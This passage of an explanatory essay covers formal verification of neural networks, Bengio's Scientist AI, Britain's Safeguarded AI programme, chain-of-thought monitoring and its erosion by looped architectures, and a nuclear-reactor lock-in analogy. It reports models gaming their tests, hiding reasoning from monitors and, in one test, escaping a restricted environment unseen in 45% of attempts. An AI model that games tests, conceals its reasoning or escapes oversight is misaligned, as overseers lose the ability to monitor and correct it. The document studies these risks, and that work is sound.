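The tank's verifier examined the network directly. Researchers compare such verifiers in an annual competition, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes. The tasks include showing that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable and that a network's plan for a power grid doesn't exceed the grid's limits by much. Many others are about robustness, which means that small enough changes to an image don't change the network's answer.

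The winner, α,β-CROWN, ran on a rented machine with one mid-range GPU. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

The networks are very small by current standards. The two transformers that classify images have 68,000 and 76,000 weights, and Kimi K3 has about 37 million times as many. Because transformers are hard to verify, the designers kept these two shallow and narrow and replaced one standard operation. The two models classify only about 60% of images correctly. For each image, the verifier has 100 seconds to show that changing each colour value by up to 1/255 cannot change the answer.

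The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million weights, has been included since 2022. But the number of teams has grown, from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to eleven in 2026.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The program that came fourth in 2026 gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want every verifier to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

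### Why the cost grows so fast

The tank's single neuron needed two cases, on and off. A network with n such neurons can need up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and a billion billion for 60.

Leading verifiers avoid most of these cases with a method called branch and bound. They first calculate rough limits on the output for all the inputs together. For the tank, the pump adds between 0 and 0.6 metres, so the next level must be between 1.7 and 9.5 metres. This range is too wide to prove the specification because the calculation doesn't account for the pump adding most when the tank is low. The verifier then splits a neuron into its on and off cases, calculates tighter limits for each, and keeps splitting only where the limits are still too wide. The amount of computation depends on how many neurons could be either on or off, so it rises with the size of the network and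 the range of inputs.

No method is likely to avoid this growth for every network. One of the competition's tasks translates 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, into networks with a single hidden layer. Each puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes its network produce a particular output. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

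These are worst cases, and developers can train networks to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 checks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The 2,994 checks that timed out took about 830 hours in total. Widening one network raised its timeouts from 658 to 1,433.

The training also made the classifiers less accurate. A classifier that Kaulen trained to resist changes of 2/255 classified 83.5% of images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. With training for changes of 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. To prove something about a frontier model, someone would first have to express a requirement such as "never helps with a cyberattack" as a condition on the model's numbers. The proof would then need a breakthrough in method as well as more computers.

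### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, would rather change how developers train a model than check every case afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced his proposal, Scientist AI, a system that predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

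*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and the case for its safety. The training data separate what people said from what is true. If a newspaper reports X, the data record that the newspaper claimed X, and the model has to estimate separately whether X is true. This should teach it to explain human goals and lies without imitating them. Training also never rewards the model for the effects of its answers, so it has no reason to learn to influence people.

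Before the system releases an answer, ordinary code uses the model to estimate the probability of harm with the answer and without it. If answering would raise the probability from 0.1% to 1%, the odds of harm would rise about tenfold. If the limit were, say, a doubling of the odds, the system would withhold the answer.

The main mathematical result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous model:

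P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

The proof groups randomly initialised models by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous model would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such answers.

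Both values are still assumptions, so the bound doesn't yet give a probability. C is the more doubtful because gradient descent might tend to reach a low loss through networks that plan and pursue goals, even if such networks are rare among random ones with the same loss. The argument also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on top of the model. The step that separates claims from facts so far has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

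LawZero now has much more money to test these assumptions. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), which will also pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026). At the prices assumed earlier, the full amount would buy little more than one training run of 10²⁶ operations.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act only with a proof of safety, and to persuade governments that such AI should always work this way. In April 2025 nine teams were developing methods for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded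 ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The programme has since changed direction, largely because general AI models improved faster than Dalrymple expected. He says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have rejected every applicant for a planned project to train specialised AI, because he expected general models to gain many of the same abilities. ARIA cancelled the project and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It then dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, writes in the programme's thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

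The results so far are modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Eight new projects, with £22 million in total funding, will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

The current programme now concentrates on proving things about the software an AI writes, not about the AI itself. This approach has a good precedent. In an earlier American programme, software with proofs of correctness, including an operating system core called seL4, withstood long attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter that carried people. But proofs about software leave some of the AI's behaviour unchecked. A secure firewall would stop some attacks, whoever launched them, but it wouldn't stop a model from deceiving its user.

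### Replacing the model or checking its output

These approaches differ greatly in how much a developer would have to replace.

| Approach | What the proof or bound covers | What the developer replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verification | The network's output for every input in a defined set | The whole model, with a much smaller one |
| Scientist AI as the main model | The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor | The form of the training data, the objective and part of post-training |
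| Scientist AI as a guardrail | The same chance, for the guardrail only | Nothing in the main model |
| Gatekeeper | The effects of each output, according to a world model | Nothing in the main model |
| Verified software | The program that the AI wrote | Nothing |

A company that adds a guardrail or gatekeeper can keep its transformer, its chips and its training methods. Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach works even if nobody can interpret the AI inside. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a LawZero director recommends using Scientist AI to monitor other companies' frontier models. Even a full switch to Scientist AI would not need new hardware, since LawZero is training parts of it with computing power donated by NVIDIA. But the switch would rule out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for pleasing its users.

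Checking outputs delays answers and blocks some that would have been harmless. A guardrail must also detect harm that a more capable model might conceal.

### What cheap proofs change

AI systems now write computer-checkable proofs of major theorems. Dalrymple and colleagues write that finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of only a few hundred lines can check one. People therefore need to trust the checker but not the AI that found the proof. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues could only outline how to train an AI to find such proofs.

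AI also helps to build verifiers. Two people spent two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 checks, 56 fewer than the winner, and made no errors.

AI can save only some of this effort. Suppose proofs take up 80% of the effort in a project, and the specification and world model take up the rest. If AI cuts the effort spent on proofs by a factor of 100, the project still takes 20.8% of the original effort. It would take 20% even if the proofs took no effort at all. AI also can't find a short proof about a large network if none exists.

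Mathematicians already agree on what a famous theorem states, but there is no agreed statement of what makes an AI system safe. Even simple specifications are easy to get wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and an AI could correctly prove that it does. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

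### Objections and replies

A safety proof needs a formal specification of harm, and critics doubt that anyone can write one precisely enough. A measurable substitute may work well until a capable system optimises for it, and then stop matching what people meant. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult, but answer that most other safety methods also need a formal goal. They suggest starting with narrow cases, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and using AI to find situations where two proposed definitions conflict. This is convincing for machines with a limited job, but with a general chatbot, people would still have to settle the conflicts that AI finds.

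The world may be too complicated to model accurately, and small errors add up. If the probability that a world model is wrong at each step is at most ε, the guarantee over n steps is only (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the chance of an error is one in a million per minute, the tank's guarantee falls to about 59% after a year.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty and allow for a range of human behaviour without predicting what people will do. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) adds that researchers can already learn some world models with measurable error. But allowing for more possibilities can make a system harder to prove safe. If the tank's model allowed for burst pipes, the verifier would reject the controller, and the owner would need a stronger pump.

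They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker only needs to predict the effects of one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every output it approves.

**Loss of capability.** Kaulen's classifiers are evidence that training a network for provability can make it less useful. LawZero says its design, Scientist AI, has no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes predictions accurate also makes deception unlikely. But the argument for accuracy assumes ever more data and computation, so it doesn't show that Scientist AI would match a transformer trained on the same budget.

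Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the concern about cost by arguing that developers could reuse specifications and verification methods for each new model, but must repeat thorough testing every time. Reuse is easier for gatekeepers that protect power grids and other systems whose rules change slowly. A general assistant constantly gets new tools and kinds of request, each of which may require an addition to the world model.

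## Safety methods that depend on the present design

People propose readable or provable designs because they can't follow what happens inside today's models. But today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, makes them easier to supervise, because a second program can read it and raise an alarm if, for example, the model writes that it is going to cheat on a test. A new architecture could end this practice.

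### Why transformers think in words

Inside a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To get a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to write a token and read it in again. A model with 60 layers can therefore take roughly 60 sequential steps before it has to write a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that on hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use its own text as working memory. People can usually follow this text because the model learned to write from human writing. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning without needing to, but further training could remove that tendency.

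Korbak and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They think the most serious risks, such as sabotage that has to go unnoticed, probably require long reasoning, but accept that some harmful actions don't. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have often written in their reasoning that they were doing so. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and answers. Korbak and colleagues still recommend it only as an addition to other methods, because a model can leave things out of its written reasoning.

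In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected AI agents to reason in vectors, which would have hidden their goals and plans. "But we were lucky," he says. If he is right, historical accident favoured safety here.

Korbak and colleagues list four ways to lose the advantage:

- Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could let the text drift away from readable English.
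- Developers could reward reasoning for looking good, which might make it less honest.
- Training the final answers to please people could change the reasoning too, since the same weights write both.
- A new architecture could reason without words.

Only the last of these requires leaving the standard transformer. The others are changes to the training recipe.

### How much the written reasoning still reveals

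AISI tests leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student up to about 6 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. AISI had warned earlier that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

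Models have also gained more control over their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described their lack of control as reassuring. OpenAI later measured how often models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning in texts of about 1,000 tokens, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16% of the time and Astra 61%. AISI found that models still struggle to maintain this control over tens of thousands of words.

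OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor, as Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. But part of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its reasoning, and that evidence becomes less reliable as monitoring gets worse.

Even reasoning that a model needs can omit something important. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on difficult medical cases, with and without certain facts about the patient. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. Then at least (50 − 40)/50 = 20% of its correct answers when it knows the patient's sex must have depended on that fact, and the reasoning should mention the fact's influence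 in at least 20% of them.

Bürger and colleagues looked only at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without writing. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and one clinical fact influenced at least 24%, but the models almost never mentioned either influence. The models needed to write to solve the case, but apparently not to take these facts into account. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when the behaviour of concern takes many consecutive steps. This would apply to the long plans that Korbak and colleagues worry about most.

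Keeping the transformer would not be enough to stop the decline in chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pre-training and some architectural changes both make models better at reasoning without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

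Extra training may restore some lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer. It improved monitoring in all three models they had deliberately made harder to monitor. Because they had done this through training rather than by changing the architecture, the result doesn't show that the method would work on an architecture with less need to write out its reasoning.

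### Reasoning in loops

Latent reasoning takes place in a model's internal vectors without ever becoming words. One design for it is the looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, which runs the same layers several times. Suppose a model has 24 layers, and the middle 12 form a loop:

1. The first six layers process the vectors for the text so far.
2. The middle 12 layers process the result, and their output becomes their own next input. The model does this eight times with the same weights.
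3. The last six layers turn the final output into probabilities for the next token.

The model stores 24 layers of weights but runs the middle 12 eight times, so each token passes through 6 + 8 × 12 + 6 = 108 layers of computation. It can therefore take about 108 steps before it writes a word, instead of 24.

*Looped World Models* (2026) reports that Ouro, a family of looped language models from 2025, used its weights two to three times as efficiently as ordinary models. It also cites models that improved predictably when they ran more loops after training. But *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes scaling by running more loops after training as unreliable.

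Loops also make training less stable. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. If 16 layers with unrelated weights each make an addition of size 1, the additions partly cancel and total about 4. A loop that makes the same addition 16 times produces a total of 16. *Loop-μP* (2026) finds that developers must therefore divide each addition by the number of loops, whereas with separate layers, dividing by the square root of the number of layers is enough.

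OpenAI is the most prominent company to use the idea. Fortune (2026) reports that part of Astra has recurrent depth, which can reduce the computation needed for each prompt. Extra loops add computation, so the saving presumably comes from using a smaller model or writing fewer tokens. Safety researchers were alarmed. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability mainly to its greater intelligence and considers the effect of the loops small. Raschka also questions whether loops have much to do with hidden reasoning. OpenAI and Raschka may be right about Astra, but a model with many more loops could do much more of its reasoning before writing.

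Developers may not need a new pre-training run to add loops, since *Inside the Loop* (2026) cites a method for retrofitting recurrence to existing models. Skipping that run would make it easier to leave the standard transformer, whether the new design is easier or harder to supervise.

### Which methods would carry over

Losing the written reasoning would matter less if researchers could read the internal vectors instead. In 2024 Paulo, Marshall and Belrose took three interpretability methods made for transformers and tried them on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. One method steers a model by adding a vector to its internal state, another reads a prediction from the middle layers, and the third recovers correct answers from the internal state of a model trained to give false ones. The methods mostly worked. Tools that follow attention heads need more adaptation, although the MOHAWK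 conversions showed that recurrent layers, like attention, have a mixing matrix.

Hybrid models keep the small networks between attention layers, so neuron descriptions should remain useful. Neurons in a looped model are harder to describe, because the same neuron runs several times for each token and may serve a different function each time. Text diffusion models raise a similar problem because they process the same passage at every refinement step.

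The table judges other methods by what they rely on.

| Method | What it relies on | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the written reasoning | The model needs words to think | Largely to hybrids, less to looped models |
| Reading neurons and vectors | The network has comparable parts | Partly, after new research |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | The model learns from examples and rewards | Yes, but developers would have to repeat it |
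| Testing for dangerous abilities | The model doesn't learn much after the test | Yes, unless the new design keeps learning |
| Watching actions and restricting access | Control of the computers around the model | Yes |

Safety methods that work from outside the model transfer best to other designs, but they have weaknesses too. In one AISI test, a monitor saw only a model's actions while the model tried to leave a restricted environment. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was the weakest of the simulated environments, and AISI tested a pre-release version of the model without its safeguards. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

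### Does a stable design give safety research time?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on safety measures that developers can quickly add to the present way of building models. They accept that a paradigm shift would make many of their safety plans inappropriate. They also assume that abilities won't jump suddenly when computation and research effort grow gradually. If they are right, developers can test a safety method on one generation of models and correct it before the next.

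A stable design is valuable because what researchers learn from one model is more likely to apply to its successor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says its approach requires leading models to keep resembling language models with readable reasoning, though developers might meet this requirement by training another model to translate internal reasoning into text.

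Looped and hybrid models still fit Shah and colleagues' broad definition of the present paradigm. A developer could therefore lose readable reasoning by adopting one, without the kind of shift they warn about. If models' abilities keep growing quickly, a stable architecture also gives researchers less time than it seems to.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, thinks most of the field is preparing for the wrong design. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that over 95% of people in AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to come from a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex. He points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, whereas a language model that had never seen grammar would not.

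Byrnes guesses that such a system could reach human level after training on about one gaming GPU. Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. Safety researchers would have to prepare while the new approach still looked useless, and much of their work on language models would not apply.

The human brain is good evidence that another powerful learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that anyone will find it soon or run it as efficiently as the brain does. Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools. AI systems now prove major theorems, which is evidence against that view, though his own test of general intelligence is closer to founding and running a billion-dollar company without human help.

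If Byrnes is right, lock-in could still delay the new approach. He expects it to struggle for money and attention until it can do things that language models can't, and he would welcome the delay. But a system that needed only one GPU could do without the data centres and software that give transformers an advantage, so lock-in would not hold it back for long once it worked. Byrnes also warns that people working on successors to language models often promote them as more controllable or interpretable, so a campaign against language models could help a design that he considers more dangerous.

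### Who gains from the alternative

Lock-in can help safety by keeping out designs that are harder to supervise, but it can also keep out safer ones. Without outside intervention, companies are more likely to adopt a looped transformer than a weight-sparse one, even though the weight-sparse one might be much easier to understand. A looped transformer runs on GPUs and keeps much of the existing software. Its developer gets the savings, while everyone shares the risk from weaker monitoring. The developer of a weight-sparse transformer would pay for 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and much of the benefit would go to the public.

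Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider monitoring when they choose an architecture, and explain the choice in the documents they publish with a model. If only one company gave up loops, it would risk higher costs than its competitors, even if all of them would prefer that nobody used loops. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that commercial and technical pressures could end readable reasoning, and recommends common standards for measuring it. With such standards, customers and governments could require every developer to meet a minimum.

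Without such a minimum, monitorability could be lost in small steps. OpenAI calls preserving it a core goal of its research, and evidently judged that some recurrent depth in Astra was compatible with that goal. A competitor could judge that a few more loops are compatible with it too.

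## Light-water reactors as a precedent

The nuclear power industry may have settled on a design that suited its first users while safer ones fell behind, as people fear AI companies will. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows its neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this design dominates largely because the US Navy developed it for submarines, giving it a head start that rival designs never overcame. This case is closer to AI than keyboards or video recorders are, because in both nuclear power and AI, people disagree about whether the dominant design is less safe than the alternatives.

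### Three kinds of reactor

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms, but in most designs a material called a moderator has to slow them down first. A coolant carries the heat away to make electricity. Engineers can choose among many combinations of moderator, coolant and fuel. According to Cowan, about 100 reactor types seemed not obviously impractical in 1955, and by 1958 engineers were seriously considering about 12.

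Ordinary water is cheap and slows neutrons well, but it also absorbs some of them. Light-water reactors therefore need enriched uranium, which contains more of the uranium isotope that splits easily. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer neutrons, so reactors that use it can run on natural uranium. But only about one part in 5,000 of natural water is heavy, and separating it is expensive. Gas-graphite reactors use blocks of carbon to slow neutrons and a gas to carry away heat.

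| | Light water | Heavy water (Canada's Candu) | Gas-graphite (Britain's AGR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Ordinary water | Heavy water | Graphite |
| Coolant | Ordinary water | Heavy water | Carbon dioxide |
| Heat per litre of core | 50–100 kilowatts | about 12 kilowatts | about 3 kilowatts |
| What holds the pressure | One thick steel vessel | Hundreds of narrow tubes | A large concrete vessel |

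Power density, the heat produced per litre of core, matters most after an accident. Fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms go on decaying. An hour after shutdown, it still gives off roughly 1.5% of full power. In a light-water core that ran at 100 kilowatts per litre, that is 1,500 watts per litre, as much as an electric heater. In the gas-cooled core it is 45 watts per litre, and the graphite absorbs much of the heat. If a pipe breaks and the coolant escapes, the operators of a light-water reactor may have only minutes to restore cooling, while those of a gas-graphite reactor may have hours.

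The pressure vessel is another weak point. If it burst, the emergency cooling system might not be able to keep the core covered. A Candu reactor uses many pressure tubes instead, so one can break without breaking the others.

Light water also has safety advantages. If the water escapes, the reactor loses its moderator and the chain reaction stops by itself. A Candu reactor keeps its moderator in a separate tank, so losing the coolant slightly speeds up the reaction until the shutdown systems stop it. A British military reactor with a graphite core caught fire at Windscale in 1957. Operators can refuel heavy-water reactors and many gas-graphite ones while they are running, which makes it easier to produce plutonium for weapons. Which design is safest depends partly on which of these dangers people worry about most.

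### From submarines to power stations

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, needed a reactor small enough to fit in a submarine. High power density was therefore an advantage, although it is a drawback after an accident on land. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the submarine *Seawolf*, but John Lindberg writes in Nuclear Engineering International that this design was less reliable. He adds that the competing gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors had military origins too, since governments wanted them for plutonium.

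After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American officials wanted to develop civilian nuclear power sooner. The quickest way was to adapt a reactor that Rickover's team had been designing for an aircraft carrier. That design became the basis of the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government body in charge of nuclear research, had wanted to do more research first, but it lost the argument.

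Cost estimates at the time gave little reason to rule out the alternatives. Cowan cites a 1954 summary of several studies that estimated the cost of electricity at 6.4 or 6.8 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour from the two kinds of light-water reactor, 6.5 from a fast breeder and 10.3 from a sodium-graphite reactor. The engineer who compiled the figures warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

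By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric, which built the Navy's reactors, had completed or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. No other design had a customer like the Navy, which would pay for a series of reactors before any had to compete with coal.

### Orders before results

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed price. It promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the Atomic Energy Commission had estimated a year earlier. General Electric and Westinghouse lost a great deal of money on 14 fixed-price plants, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Department of Energy. But the low prices convinced electricity companies that light-water reactors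 had become cheap, and many ordered plants without a guaranteed price.

The first full-scale light-water plants began operating in 1968 and 1969. By then, customers had already ordered another 70 gigawatts of capacity, or about 70 large reactors. Cowan points out that the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation in 1968 had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was 926 megawatts. In Cowan's model, people abandon a good technology after a few bad results, but these customers committed to light water before they had any results from plants of the size they were buying.

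American and European reactor choices influenced each other. France had developed its own gas-graphite reactor, but American subsidies for plants in Europe covered only types that Americans had tested at home. The rush of American orders also looked to Europeans like evidence of a breakthrough. Cowan argues that when Europeans then gave up gas-graphite for light water, their switch could only strengthen American companies' belief in light water. Each side took the other's orders as evidence, although neither had much operating experience.

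It is less clear that building more reactors made them cheaper. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant reduced the cost of later ones by 12% and completing the second reduced it by another 4%. Yet Gillespie and colleagues found that real construction costs rose throughout the period. They list inexperienced buyers, larger and more complex reactors, and stricter safety requirements as likely causes. About half of the companies bought only one reactor, so they could not apply what they had learned to a second. Expected savings therefore probably did more than actual savings to establish light-water reactors. This is still path dependence, but it differs from Arthur's model, in which the technology steadily improves.

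### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan's evidence includes load factors, which compare the electricity a plant produces with what it would produce if it always ran at full power. Up to 1987, light-water and gas-graphite reactors both averaged 63%, while heavy-water reactors averaged 73%. Heavy-water reactors therefore produced about 16% more electricity than the other two types for the same capacity. Cowan also reports that power from Pickering, a heavy-water station in Ontario, cost about 75% as much as power from Zion 2, a light-water reactor in Illinois.

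These figures don't isolate the effect of the design. Most of the heavy-water experience came from Canada, where one company ran most of the reactors, and a single pair of plants may differ in many other ways. Cowan acknowledges that the load factors don't control for differences in regulation. If each country is given equal weight, light water looks much better because of Belgium and Sweden, but still worse than heavy water.

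Later results have been more favorable to light water. American reactors, nearly all of them light-water, had an average load factor below 60% in 1980 but have been at around 90% since the early 2000s. *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, a series on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, argues with the benefit of this experience that much of the early optimism was technically justified. At Pickering, on the other hand, a pressure tube broke in 1983, and Ontario's electricity company spent the next decade replacing the tubes in four reactors. The operators shut the reactor down safely after the break, so the accident supports the safety argument for tubes as well as the economic argument against them.

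Britain chose differently in 1965, when it picked the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) over light water for a new station at Dungeness. The station didn't produce electricity until 1983. Engineers had scaled up a small prototype about twentyfold, much as American manufacturers were doing with light water. But Cowan notes that since the mid-1980s AGRs had looked better than other technologies in reliability and availability. The AGR would have ranked near the bottom in a comparison of designs in 1980, but might have ranked at the top in 1988. A design's performance at any one time depends heavily on how many of its faults engineers have fixed.

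Gillespie and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for light water's success. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for experiments and demonstration plants of several types, and the light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable. Heavy-water, sodium-graphite, fast breeder and organic-moderated reactors all failed in the American market. The Commission largely concentrated on light water only after alternatives had failed in its second round of demonstration plants.

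The Commission's trials are good evidence that choosing light water was reasonable, since they included some rivals. They are weaker evidence that light water was inherently better. The Navy had already spent years fixing light water's problems, so the trials compared a fairly mature design with immature ones. AI researchers face the same difficulty when they compare a well-tuned transformer with a new architecture.

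Cowan concedes that nobody can prove light-water reactors inferior, because nobody knows how good the other designs would have become with the same investment. Other writers make much stronger claims than the evidence supports. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) says light water blocked safer and more economical solutions, and The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* describes the dominant design as inherently tending toward catastrophe.

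The economic case is probably second-degree path dependence at most, in Liebowitz and Margolis's classification, because buyers in 1963 had no reliable way to know whether heavy water would have been cheaper. It could be third-degree if a few more years of trials would have revealed a better reactor, as the Commission's wish for more research suggests. But Britain's experience at Dungeness makes it hard to believe that a few years would have been enough.

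The case for a market error is stronger on safety, because the people who chose reactors did not bear all the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident. Gillespie and colleagues estimate that this protection was worth at least as much through 2005 as the Commission spent on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972, though they call the value highly uncertain. With full liability, companies might have paid more for a design that was easier to keep cool, or they might not have built reactors at all.

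### Adding safety to the chosen design

Electricity companies bought all the American plants of that era between 1963 and 1975. The most serious American accident, a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, happened in 1979. By then, switching to another type of reactor would have meant abandoning the ones that companies had already built or started, so regulators required changes to those instead.

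Most of these changes added protection around the core. Engineers already relied on emergency pumps, backup generators and a strong containment building to compensate for light water's need for constant cooling. Lindberg writes that accidents led to more redundancy in such systems, but that neither governments nor electricity companies pushed for other kinds of reactor. He expects a crisis of confidence in light water would more likely end nuclear power than bring in a different design.

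At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the backup generators that powered the cooling pumps, and three light-water cores melted. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. But engineers did greatly improve the existing design. The AP1000, a light-water reactor from Westinghouse, can cool itself for three days without pumps because water flows down from tanks above the core. The Cato Institute describes reactors of this generation as evolved from the dominant designs, not radically new.

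These improvements have not made nuclear power cheap. Two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, finished in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Part of the expense came from building a complicated plant for the first time in decades. The added safety systems are not entirely to blame, since the AP1000 was supposed to need fewer pumps and valves than its predecessors.

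### Rules written for light water

American reactor licensing rules date from 1956 and evolved alongside light-water reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026), which took over safety regulation in the 1970s, acknowledges that it developed its existing requirements primarily for them. Designers of other reactors could still apply, but *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains that they often had to seek exemptions, which took time and money.

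Containment is an example. The traditional approach relies on a single strong building to keep radioactive material in. Some gas-cooled reactors use tiny fuel particles, each with a coating that holds in the radioactive material even at very high temperatures. If a rule requires a particular kind of building, the designer may have to pay for both the building and the coating. A new set of rules, Part 53, lets designers combine several barriers if they can show that the barriers work together.

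Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, seven years after Congress asked for rules that would suit any type of reactor. Officials expect it to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). Orrick warns that this flexibility leaves applicants with more of the work of showing that their designs are safe. Another new rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, lets applicants use earlier government approvals of demonstration reactors to support their applications.

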